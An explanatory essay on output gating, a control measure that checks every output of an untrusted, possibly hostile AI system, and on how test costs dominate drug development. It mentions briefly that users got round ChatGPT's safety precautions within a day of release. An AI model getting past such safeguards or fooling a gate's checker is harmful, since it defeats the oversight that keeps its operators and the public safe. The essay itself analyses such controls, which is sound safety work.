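# When testing an AI-generated candidate costs more than producing it

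## Output gating and the cost of a test compared with the cost of a candidate

Output gating is a way of using an AI system that people have no good reason to trust. A separate procedure, the gate, checks each output the system produces, and only those that pass are released. The outputs might be computer programs, plans, mathematical proofs or designs for new molecules. Whoever runs the gate doesn't need to know how the system produced them.

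Safety then depends on the checker. The proposing system can be enormous, opaque, usually wrong, or even hostile, and the arrangement is still safe as long as the check is correct and someone has the resources to run it on every output. Proposals for gates focus mostly on correctness and less on the cost of running the check, probably because the checks in the standard examples cost almost nothing.

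In drug discovery and materials science, checks are often expensive. A *candidate* in these fields is a proposed molecule, material or hypothesis that nobody has yet shown to work. The *decisive test* is the experiment or trial that settles whether the candidate does what its proposer claims, which can mean years of trials in patients or a difficult synthesis. AI systems can produce thousands of candidates, and operating a gate is very different if each candidate needs a test that costs far more than producing it did.

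### Why proofs suit a gate

Output gating is easiest in formal mathematics, where a proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid proof can take an enormous search, while checking one only requires confirming that each step obeys a rule. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases an entire safety programme on this difference between finding and checking. Its model checker is the one for Metamath, a computer language for writing proofs. The checker is 300 lines of Python, runs in linear time (a proof twice as long takes twice as long to check), and can handle any proof from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for nearly all of mathematics.

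In their gate, people write a specification, which is a formal statement of what a program must and must not do. An AI system writes the program, along with a proof that the program meets the specification. Computer scientists call this pairing proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. The checker, which the AI must not write, then checks the proof, and the hardware runs only programs whose proofs pass.

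Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people need to understand only the specification and the few hundred lines of the checker. Nobody has to read the proof itself, which may be too complicated for any human to follow when it is about a modern AI system. An operating system could also keep a record of the programs it has already checked, so that it checks each one only once.

This also applies outside AI. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product, a problem behind much of internet security. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. Cook concludes that an unreliable generative AI is tolerable wherever checking is that much easier than generating.

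A proof is about symbols, though, and most of what people fear from AI would happen in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part architecture to connect the two. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the system or its output satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The strictest certificate is a proof that no violation can happen, and weaker ones put an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The paper suggests that, for automated medical research, the specification could limit how harmful a proposed molecule may be. The world model would then have to predict what the molecule does inside a human body, and the verifier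 would have to show that the predicted harm stays under the limit.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes a similar arrangement called a "gatekeeper". Frontier AI models produce the proof certificates, a formally verified program checks them, and teams of humans audit the world models, which are the root of trust for everything else.

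The proof holds only relative to the world model, so its guarantee about reality depends on how accurate that model is. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. If the proof is flawless but the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each of *n* steps, the specification should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error chance of 0.1% per step and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is only about 37%.

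For biology, the world model can't come from theory alone. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a given molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts, such as those about human cells, that researchers must infer from data and observation rather than deduce from physics. The check at the gate may still be cheap, but someone must first pay for the experiments behind the model.

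Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval. A company has to satisfy experts at the US Food and Drug Administration before it may sell a new drug, and under their scheme an AI developer would have to show that its system meets agreed standards, with fully automatic enforcement. The comparison illustrates the rule well enough but is an odd choice for illustrating the cost, since drug companies get much of their evidence from clinical trials, which a 300-line program cannot replace.

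### What makes a task easy to check

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that a task should have if people are to train AI on it easily:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
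5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are, and doesn't merely pass or fail them.

Wei, an AI researcher, cares about this because of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and needs a score for each of a great many attempts. Wei therefore proposes the "verifier's law", which is that how easily people can train AI to do a task is "proportional" to how well they can check the results. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes much the same claim about which jobs AI will automate first, and uses it to explain why progress has been fast in maths and code but slower in work that needs context and common sense.

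Wei's essay offers no scale for verifiability, so "proportional" is too strong. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks so far, and that nearly all of those are easy to check. But Wei also notes that a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular, so we would expect popular benchmarks to be easy to check anyway. The weaker claim that fast, cheap scoring helps a lot seems safe.

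Finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side one is a task with all five properties. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates programs, scores them and creates new ones from the best, has worked on puzzles of this kind. A computer can score each attempt instantly, and there is no dispute about which of two hexagons is smaller.

A diet is at the other end. Proposing that people eat only bison and broccoli takes seconds, but Wei says that finding out whether the diet benefits a general population would take years. It would also take many volunteers, who differ from one another and don't all follow the diet, so the diet does badly on scalability and noise as well as speed. Wei adds that many scientific hypotheses are like this.

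Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. A competition maths problem becomes trivial to mark once there is an answer key, and a set of good test cases lets a website grade thousands of programs that would be tedious to read. As with building a world model, people do the hard work once, beforehand, and every later check takes little effort. This is worthwhile when many proposed solutions share one answer key. In drug discovery, the key for a new molecule is mostly what the trial is meant to find out, and a key for one molecule is only partly useful for the next.

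### The cost of one confirmed success

Whether a check counts as easy depends on what you compare it with. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) compares it with solving the problem. Running a program is easier than writing it, the proof assistant Lean can confirm a proof that was hard to find, and clicking on a web address shows whether a language model invented it. Wei's diet involves a different comparison, between checking an idea and merely having it. A small calculation shows how much the two comparisons can differ.

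Let *g* be the cost of generating one candidate and *t* the cost of putting it through the decisive test. Let *p* be the *base rate*, the share of candidates that would pass a test that made no errors, and let *s* be the share of working candidates that the actual test detects. A laboratory that generates *N* candidates and tests them all spends *N*(*g* + *t*). Of those candidates *pN* work, and the test picks up *spN*. Dividing the spending by the successes makes *N* drop out:

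cost per confirmed success = (*g* + *t*) / (*p* × *s*)

This assumes that the test has no false positives, meaning it never passes a candidate that doesn't work, and that every candidate gets the full test.

The cost reversal occurs when testing a candidate costs more than producing it (*t* > *g*). Suppose, as a hypothetical but plausible example, that a candidate costs $1,000 to generate and $50,000 to test, the base rate is 2%, and the test detects every working candidate. The laboratory then generates and tests an average of fifty candidates for each one that works, at $51,000 each, for a total of $2.55 million.

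| Case (*s* = 1 throughout) | *g* | *t* | *p* | Cost per confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1,000 | $50,000 | 2% | $2,550,000 |
| Free generation | $0 | $50,000 | 2% | $2,500,000 |
| Test at half the price | $1,000 | $25,000 | 2% | $1,300,000 |
| Base rate doubled | $1,000 | $50,000 | 4% | $1,275,000 |
| Near-free check, as with proofs | $1,000 | $0.01 | 2% | $50,000.50 |
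| Near-free check and free generation | $0 | $0.01 | 2% | $0.50 |

Making generation free saves the laboratory only 2%, because generation accounted for $1,000 of every $51,000 it spent. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process can't save more than that part's share of the total. Where a check costs a cent, free generation cuts the cost of a success from about $50,000 to fifty cents. Cheap generation therefore has dramatic effects in mathematics and programming, but it would be a mistake to expect the same in a field where tests make up most of the cost.

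Doubling the base rate, by contrast, halves the cost per success whatever *g* and *t* are. With a base rate of 4%, the cost per success returns to $2.55 million only when each candidate costs $52,000 to generate, so a generator that is twice as accurate is worth having even at fifty times the price per candidate. When a test costs more than a candidate, it makes sense to spend heavily on thinking before testing, and a system that produces more candidates of the same quality is close to worthless. Cheap generation can still help indirectly if the laboratory uses the extra candidates to select better ones for testing, but the benefit then comes from a higher *p*.

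The test's sensitivity enters the formula in the same way as the base rate. A test that misses one working candidate in five (*s* = 0.8) raises the starting cost to about $3.19 million. The missed candidates don't appear in the accounts, because a rejected drug that would have worked looks the same as one that wouldn't have.

### Proposing, solving and checking

People often say that verifying is easier than generating, and others respond with counterexamples like the diet. Both can be right about the same field, because "generating" can mean either proposing a candidate or finding one that works. In the worked example, proposing a candidate costs $1,000 and testing it costs $50,000, but finding one that works costs $2.55 million, which is 51 times the price of a single test.

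This holds whatever the numbers, because anyone who finds a working candidate by this method has to test it and all the failures that came before it. The cost of finding a working candidate divided by the cost of testing one is (*g* + *t*) / (*p* × *s* × *t*), which can never fall below 1 / (*p* × *s*), or fifty in the example. The cost reversal therefore applies only to proposing a candidate versus checking it, and doesn't contradict the familiar claim that solving a problem costs more than checking a solution.

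For someone running a gate, the relevant price is that of proposals, because solutions can't be distinguished from failures before testing. In the example, 49 out of 50 candidates fail, and the gate's operator has to pay to test all of them. For each working candidate, the proposer spends $50,000 and the gate's operator spends $2.5 million. The comparison in Yang's essay explains why anyone would want to hand the search over to a machine, but the gate's operator can't use it to set a testing budget.

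Dalrymple and colleagues argue that checking a candidate is easier than producing it, just as a needle in a haystack is much easier to recognise than to find. This is right for proofs, but in the drug example every candidate costs $50,000 to test, including the ones that fail.

Another advantage of proofs is that the proposer can send evidence along with the answer. For example, it is easy to produce a number by multiplying two large primes, but very hard to confirm from the number alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the proposer attaches the factors, checking is easy. A gate for proofs or programs can require such evidence and reject every output that lacks it, even correct ones, which shifts the work onto the proposer. A gate for molecules can require reasons, simulations and references to the literature, and these may well raise confidence in a molecule, but none of them settles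 whether it is toxic in the way that the two factors settle the question about the number.

### Tests that are hard for other reasons

Expense is only one of the things that can be wrong with a test, and the remedies differ.

A noisy test gives the wrong answer some of the time. Suppose that a test passes 5% of the candidates that don't work, and that the base rate is still 2%. Out of 1,000 candidates, 20 work and 980 don't, and 49 of the 980 pass. Even if all 20 working candidates pass too, most of the 69 that pass don't work. Testing those 69 again would reduce the 49 to two or three, provided that the errors in the second round are independent of those in the first. This kind of noise can therefore be reduced by spending more on repeated tests. Repetition doesn't remove errors that recur every time, such as those that occur because the test measures something slightly different from what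 people care about.

Some checks are impossible no matter how much anyone spends on them. It is trivial to write a program that stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop (Turing's halting problem). In practice, testing also cannot show that a system is safe on *all* inputs, because testers can only try some of them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Partly for this reason, they argue for proofs over tests. Where a proof is out of reach, testing can only bound how often failures happen, and a tighter bound requires more testing. In their example, if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once per million miles. (Concluding this with 95% confidence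 would take about three million miles.) Even that conclusion may no longer hold if other drivers change how they behave around such cars.

*Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on how to evaluate AI capabilities, calls a task "fuzzy" to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it's hard to check whether anyone achieved it. It seems better to treat these two problems separately. "Never give harmful advice" is a fuzzy instruction because people disagree about what counts as harm, and spending more money won't resolve that. Whether more patients survive on a new drug is a clear question, but a trial to answer it costs a lot.

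Expert reading takes effort that is separate from the cost of experiments, though people easily confuse the two. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) is about scientific papers. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise, labour and time, which worked as a rough filter on what reached reviewers. AI has removed much of the work of writing without reducing the work of checking nearly as much. A reviewer still has to find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover the author's unstated assumptions, and judge whether the evidence supports the claims, and every other careful reader has to repeat this work.

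Ma doubts that better AI alone will fix the problem. Automated checkers still miss too many of the significant errors in manuscripts, and even if the best systems become reliable, paper mills can go on using worse ones. Ma proposes a "blueprint", a map of a paper's claims, evidence and assumptions that the author draws once, so that people and machines can check the argument piece by piece. The idea comes from large formalisation projects in Lean, and it might well help with papers, though so far there is only a prototype. A blueprint organises information the author already has, so it doesn't reduce the cost of a synthesis or a trial, which is needed to get information nobody has yet.

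### Abundant ideas and scarce tests

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), an article based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that AI agents (language models that can plan, use tools and work through a task in steps) have made ideas and candidate solutions abundant and relatively cheap. It says that validation has had no comparable help and remains slow and costly, and that the gap is widening in most disciplines. Mathematics and computer science are the exceptions, because computers can check the results. Even in mathematics, Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's work on the proof-writing system Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing results faster than mathematicians can read them.

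The article describes several burdens under the heading of validation, and the formula above captures only the simplest, which is money. A laboratory with a bigger budget can run more tests, and it can use the cost per success to work out roughly what to expect.

*Latency* is the time from starting a test to having its result. Cell lines take time to grow and chemical reactions take time to finish, and as DeepMind concedes, automation doesn't change that. Running tests in parallel gives more results per year, but each result still takes as long to arrive. Latency matters most when each round of tests is meant to guide the next. If a test takes a year, a research group gets ten rounds of learning in a decade, however many candidates it tests in each round.

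Capacity is the number of tests that the available people, instruments and buildings can handle, and it limits *throughput*, the number of candidates tested per unit of time. DeepMind reports that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in facilities, and more hypotheses will make the queue longer. Ma states the general condition for scientific papers: the effort of checking one item, multiplied by the number of items, has to stay within what the community can manage. Candidates beyond that limit have to wait. A facility that can run 100 tests a year at a base rate of 2% will find about two working candidates a year, whether the queue holds a thousand or a million. New facilities can relieve a shortage of capacity, but not latency, and they take years to build.

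The last burden is hazard, the harm that a test can do. Checking a false proof hurts nobody, but a drug trial gives volunteers the untested drug that the gate is supposed to hold back, so the test is already a small release. Wei's five properties include neither hazard nor money as such, which makes sense for a list about training AI on computers, where a failed attempt costs almost nothing and injures no one.

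DeepMind's diagnosis fits the arithmetic well, but the article supports it with interviews and cases and doesn't measure the gap. DeepMind also sells the kind of agent the article describes, though that would probably bias it towards exaggerating what agents can do rather than stressing what they can't.

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the result was public, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, a DeepMind agent that generates and ranks hypotheses. Within two days it returned five possible explanations. The top-ranked one matched the team's finding that some superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. DeepMind says that this insight would have saved the team years. That may be right, since a good hypothesis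 at the outset can prevent a lot of unproductive research. But without the experiments the team had already done, nobody would have known that the top answer was correct. A laboratory without those results would still have had to test the hypotheses, with the ranking as a suggested order.

The other case is about the quality of candidates. Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He picked two from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked the scarring and also promoted regeneration. If agents choose better than experts, that would raise *p*, which produces the large savings in the formula. Five drugs are too few to establish this, because randomly splitting the same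 five into a group of two and a group of three would put both effective drugs in the group of three 30% of the time. The tests also used only cells, and it would take a trial in patients to show whether either drug helps people with liver scarring.

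## What it costs to test a drug candidate in people

Peltz tested his five drugs on live liver cells, which is an early and cheap stage of drug testing. A drug that does well in cells usually goes on to animals and then to three phases of trials in people, and its developer can give up at any point. Rentosertib, a pill for a lung disease, is a good example because AI systems picked its target and designed its molecule, and it has reached the last phase.

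### One candidate from the laboratory to Phase III

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually scars the lungs and eventually kills. Approved drugs slow the decline but don't reverse it. According to Hindustan Times' *An AI revolution in drugmaking is under way*, researchers at the biotech company Insilico Medicine set out in 2019 to find a new treatment by training an AI system on data about the disease. The system pointed to the protein TNIK as a target, and a second system proposed molecules that would bind to it without being too toxic or unstable. Human chemists then made and tested a shortlist. Insilico says it had a candidate after 18 months, rather than the more usual four and a half years.

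Tests at this stage check whether the molecule does what its designers intended in cells and animals, and whether it is safe enough to give to a person. *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account, reports that rentosertib did well in laboratory and animal models of lung, kidney and skin fibrosis, and that it entered human trials about 30 months after the project began.

**Phase I** trials test safety and dose, with little attention to benefit. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), they typically enroll 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and last several months. Doctors watch for side effects and measure how the body absorbs and clears the drug. Insilico tested rentosertib in healthy people in Australia, New Zealand and China, and found it safe, with no significant build-up in the body.

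**Phase II** tests whether the drug helps people who have the disease, and at what dose. It can involve up to several hundred patients and take from several months to two years. Insilico's trial was a Phase IIa, the smaller and earlier kind, with 71 patients at 22 sites in China. The trial randomly assigned patients to four groups, and neither they nor their doctors knew who was getting which treatment. Eighteen patients took 30 mg once a day, eighteen took 30 mg twice a day, eighteen took 60 mg once a day, and seventeen took a placebo, all for 12 weeks.

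The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. Side effects were about equally common in all groups.

That's encouraging, but the groups are tiny. The 95% confidence interval runs from +10.9 to +185.9 mL for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to +75.6 mL for the placebo group. Combining the two gives a difference of about 119 mL, with a margin of error of roughly 125 mL either way, so the trial doesn't quite rule out that the drug did nothing. The 60 mg group was also one of three that Insilico could have highlighted. And FVC is a noisy measurement: in two patients it changed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, six times the gain that Insilico reports for the drug. (The company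 also analysed the results without those two.)

**Phase III** has to show that the benefit is real and lasting, and that rarer harms don't outweigh it. According to the FDA, these trials typically involve 300 to 3,000 people and last one to four years. In July 2026, Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* announced a placebo-controlled trial in 320 patients, each treated for 52 weeks. The first patient took a dose in September. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial will run at 47 centres in China and that its main outcome is the yearly rate of FVC decline.

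The larger trial needs many more patients because random error shrinks only with the square root of their number. If half of the 320 take the drug, that group will be about nine times as large as the group of eighteen. Its margin of error will be about a third as wide, or 29 mL instead of 87 mL, if patients vary as much as before. Each patient in the larger trial also needs a year of treatment and measurements.

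Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase III "under favorable conditions" (quoted in Insilico Medicine, 2026). Approval would then come in 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after the project began. If AI did save three years in the laboratory, it shortened a process that would have taken thirteen or fourteen years by a little less than a quarter.

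### The price of each phase

Rentosertib has already done better than most candidates. BIO, the American biotech trade association, and two data companies counted how often drug developers moved candidates from one phase to the next between 2011 and 2020. They found that 52% of candidates went from Phase I to Phase II, 29% from Phase II to Phase III, and 58% from Phase III to an application for approval. Regulators approved 91% of the applications. Multiplying these rates shows that about 8% of candidates that enter Phase I, or one in twelve or thirteen, become approved drugs.

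Phase II has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first test of a theory about a disease in people who have it. Cells and animals are often poor substitutes for patients.

The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by an early-stage biotech investor, takes its costs from a 2024 report for the US Department of Health and Human Services. Work before human trials costs $11.8 million per drug, or 7% of the total. A Phase III trial costs about $90 million, and studies after approval add about $40 million. Based on the report's percentages, Phases I and II together cost around $25 million. The table below assumes $5 million for Phase I and $20 million for Phase II, rounds the other costs, and leaves out studies after approval. The years in the table are BIO's averages and include the gaps between trials.

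| Stage | Typical number of people | Average years | Cost per candidate | Share that advances | Candidates needed per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animals | none | varies | $12 million | (not counted) | 12.6 |
| Phase I | 20–100 | 2.3 | $5 million | 52% | 12.6 |
| Phase II | up to several hundred | 3.6 | $20 million | 29% | 6.5 |
| Phase III | 300–3,000 | 3.3 | $90 million | 58% | 1.9 |
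| Regulator's review | none | 1.3 | $5 million | 91% | 1.1 |

Testing a candidate through every stage costs $132 million. Multiplying each stage's cost by the number of candidates that reach it per approved drug, then adding the results, gives a cost per confirmed success of about $520 million.

The previous section's formula for this cost assumed that every candidate gets the full test. Drug developers avoid that by stopping early. If they took all 12.6 candidates through every stage, one approval would cost about $1.7 billion, and many more patients would take drugs that don't work.

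Early stopping also makes the cost reversal milder than the price of a Phase III trial suggests. For a candidate that completes them, trials and review cost $120 million, or ten times the laboratory work. But the average candidate drops out long before the end and uses only $29 million of them, about two and a half times the laboratory work. (That work includes a lot of testing too, so the ratio would be much higher if *g* covered only the AI's proposal.)

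### Why estimates run from $161 million to $4.54 billion

Published estimates of the cost of developing an approved drug differ by a factor of 28 because people disagree about what to include, as The Century of Biology explains. Everyone counts the out-of-pocket spending on the drug itself. Many also count what the company spent on drugs that failed, and many add the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited.

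A study by Sertkaya and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* (2024) shows how much the average cost of a drug depends on which costs are counted. From the same data, it estimates $173 million out of pocket, $516 million including failures, and $879 million including failures and the cost of capital.

The cost of capital is a large part of a drug's cost because development takes so long. At the commonly assumed rate of 10.5% a year, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. Early spending grows the most, so a faster laboratory phase saves more when the cost of capital is included than it does in cash.

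The most quoted estimate is from DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), who used confidential data from ten companies on 106 drugs. They estimated that each approval cost $1.4 billion out of pocket, including failures, and $2.6 billion with the cost of capital added, in 2013 dollars. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used public financial filings, which covered 63 of the 355 drugs the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018. They estimated a median cost of just under $1 billion per drug and a mean of $1.3 billion, in 2018 dollars. Both figures include failures and the cost of capital, at the same 10.5% annual rate as the 2016 study.

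So accounting doesn't explain why DiMasi's estimate is about twice Wouters's, but the difference in samples probably does. DiMasi's team got confidential data from mostly large companies. Wouters's team used public filings, which reveal the cost of a single drug mainly when the company is small and has few others. Outsiders can check the filings but not the confidential data. Either sample could be unrepresentative, so it seems safest to treat $1 billion to $3 billion as the range for a drug with everything included.

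News reports tend to cite the high end of the estimates. The $2.6 billion in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) matches DiMasi's figure, and the $2.8 billion in Mint's *AI is transforming the pharma industry for the better* is close to what DiMasi's team got after adding post-approval research. These figures are mostly the cost of failures and waiting, though readers could easily take them for the price of testing one drug.

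### Eroom's law

In 2012, Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. This trend is called Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, because it is the reverse of the exponential fall in the price of computer chips. Over sixty years, that rate raises research spending per approved drug about a hundredfold.

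Over the same period, scientists became much better at finding candidates. The Century of Biology notes that the price of reading DNA has fallen exponentially and many other laboratory methods have improved quickly, yet the number of new drugs approved each year stays around 50. It attributes most of this trend to the rising cost of trials. George Yancopoulos, a co-founder of the biotech company Regeneron, has said that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company began in 1988 and can now cost $500,000. Trials aren't getting faster, either. The health data company IQVIA (2026) reports that end-to-end development now takes as long as at any point in the past decade.

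Eroom's law is a good reason to doubt that cheaper candidates will be enough to make drugs cheaper to develop, because they haven't been for decades. It doesn't prove that the new laboratory methods were useless, since drugs might have become even more expensive without them.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

The first count appeared in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a 2024 paper from the consultancy BCG by Jayanth and several colleagues. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase I, 21 succeeded. This is the source of the widely quoted "80–90%" success rate, compared with a historical average of 40–65%. In Phase II, four out of ten succeeded.

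Luck doesn't easily explain the Phase I result, because even with an ordinary success rate of 65%, 21 or more successes out of 24 would happen only about 1% of the time. The Phase II result could easily be luck, since with an ordinary rate of 29%, ten drugs would produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

The reason for the Phase I advantage is also unclear. The AI may be good at avoiding toxic molecules, or its users may have picked well-understood targets where unexpected problems are rare. IQVIA made a fairer comparison, between AI-enabled and other programmes at similar small companies, and also found a benefit. The AI-enabled programmes had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years.

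Later reports have often repeated the 2024 count without adding much to it. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites PitchBook, which sells data on private companies and put the Phase II success rate of AI-focused biotechs at 40%, against an industry average of 29%. PitchBook's Phase I ranges are the same as in the BCG study, and it noted that these companies had completed just ten trials. PitchBook is probably reusing the earlier evidence, which isn't enough to confirm that AI improves success rates.

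The reported Phase II figure rose in 2026, when PYMNTS, a business news site, gave a 45% "advancement rate" for "AI-native biotechs" against 29% industrywide, "based on limited clinical data". The 29% matches both PitchBook's average and BIO's rate for 2011 to 2020. The origin of the 45% is unclear, and the site's summary gives no number of drugs and no definition of "AI-native". One more success would turn four out of ten into five out of eleven, which is 45%. The figure may not have come from that, but a single trial can produce such a rise in samples this small. It would take around 70 completed Phase II programmes to reliably distinguish a true rate of 45% from one of 29%.

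"Advancement" means only that the company started the next phase, a decision that depends on its money and its willingness to take risks as well as on the data. Rentosertib counts as a Phase II advance, even though its trial results didn't quite rule out a benefit of zero.

*Must AI cure cancer?*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, reports that Goldman Sachs found an overall success rate of about 10% in a larger sample of roughly 100 AI-developed candidates, compared with 6% historically. This can't be a simple count of approved drugs, because the FDA had approved no AI-discovered drug by December 2025 (Singh 2026, *AI in drug discovery*). The bank must have estimated at least part of the rate from earlier phases. In the model that Mint cites, which does something similar, early improvements alone could lift success across the whole pipeline from 5–10% to 9–18%. Both estimates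 depend on the extra candidates that pass Phase I doing as well in later phases as ordinary drugs do. They might do worse if the AI removes candidates that would have failed for toxicity but not those that don't work.

Singh is more pessimistic, arguing that AI has sped up the early stages without demonstrably changing the 90% failure rate in trials. In 2025, companies shelved several AI-designed drugs after Phase II or saw no sign that they worked. Bilodeau adds VRG50635, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS. Verge Genomics identified it with AI, but it didn't get past an early trial.

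Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, has the best result so far. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* reports that in two Phase III trials with a combined 1,801 patients, about 30% of those on the drug ended up with completely clear skin. In June 2026 Takeda announced that zasocitinib had also beaten Sotyktu, a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb, in a direct comparison. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu. The FDA has since accepted Takeda's application, based on results from nearly 3,000 patients, and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. Approval would probably make zasocitinib the first AI-designed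 drug on the market.

Sotyktu blocks the same protein, TYK2, so Takeda had good reason to think that blocking TYK2 would help people with psoriasis. AI contributed a better molecule for doing so. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether AI can choose the right protein, and Phase II trials often fail because the protein was the wrong one. Rentosertib is a better test of that ability because nobody had linked its target, TNIK, to fibrosis before.

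### Where an improvement saves the most

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a perspective article published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026, calls the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) summarises the article as saying that AI has become good at identifying candidates but has done little to show that they will work in people, and that AI-derived drugs get stuck in Phase II like other drugs.

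The costs and success rates in the table above allow a rough estimate of what a 20% improvement at each stage would be worth. These are the savings per approved drug, out of $520 million, and they ignore the cost of capital:

| Stage | Stage costs 20% less | 20% fewer failures | Success rate 20% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animals | $30 million | (not counted) | (not counted) |
| Phase I | $13 million | $33 million | $36 million |
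| Phase II | $26 million | $113 million | $57 million |
| Phase III | $34 million | $65 million | $86 million |

With 20% fewer failures in Phase II, the failure rate falls from 71% to 57% and the success rate rises from 29% to 43%. The company then needs a third fewer candidates to get one into Phase III. It saves the cost of discovering the extra candidates and taking them through two phases of trials, which is far more than any 20% price cut would save.

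The last column shows that the ranking depends on what "20% better" means. If it means that success rates rise by a fifth, Phase III ranks first, because a drug that fails there has already used up the most money. The case for concentrating on Phase II is that it has the most failures to remove. Either way, better candidates save much more than cheaper ones.

### Is discovery or testing the constraint?

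Bruce Booth, a biotech venture capitalist, published an essay in October 2026 on what he calls "drug abundance". *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Booth believes in AI for biology but expects the surge in candidates to lower the industry's overall research productivity. Pearlman agrees, and compares AI to a sports car that still has to wait in the queue for a toll booth.

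Others in the industry describe the same queue. In Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value*, Jean-Philippe Vert, chief executive of the AI company Bioptimus, says that getting a candidate to trials used to take five to seven years and now takes less than two. He worries that too many candidates will arrive at once, when it is already hard to find enough patients. In R&D World's *Only 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials get approved*, Jonas Béal of Owkin, another AI drug company, says that finding new ideas is "easy and cheap, to some extent", but validating them is expensive and slow. Ben Liu, chief executive of Formation Bio, says he offered a promising drug to a pharmaceutical company and was told it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop.

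Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* supports this with a chart showing that the number of drugs in development has doubled while approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. Formation develops drugs rather than discovering them, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Approvals would stay flat if trials were the constraint, but they would also stay flat if the additional candidates were worse than the old ones, which would make discovery the constraint.

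The Century of Biology gives the best defence of drug discovery, though its author invests in the field. Some advances in choosing drugs have clearly raised success rates. Drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed, and biologics (drugs made from large biological molecules such as antibodies) succeed about twice as often as conventional small molecules. If AI doubled the success rate in Phase II alone, to 58%, the cost per approval in the table would fall from $520 million to about $350 million.

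According to the defence, the 7% figure is also commonly misused, because it counts discovery costs for only one successful drug. A company has to discover the failures as well, and with those included, laboratory work comes to 29% of the $520 million. Laboratory work is also a large share of costs for small biotech companies, which often sell a drug before the expensive trials begin. Nimbus Therapeutics, for example, sold zasocitinib to Takeda in 2022 for $4 billion upfront.

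Booth worries that if AI doubles the number of drug candidates, companies that can't afford twice as many trials will leave half of them untested. Defenders of discovery are mostly making a different point, about the candidates' quality, and they are right that a higher success rate lowers the cost per approval.

Even if AI became so good that every candidate worked, an approved drug would still cost $132 million, down from $520 million, and trials and review would account for $120 million of that. At BIO's average durations, it would still take more than ten years to get from the start of Phase I to approval.

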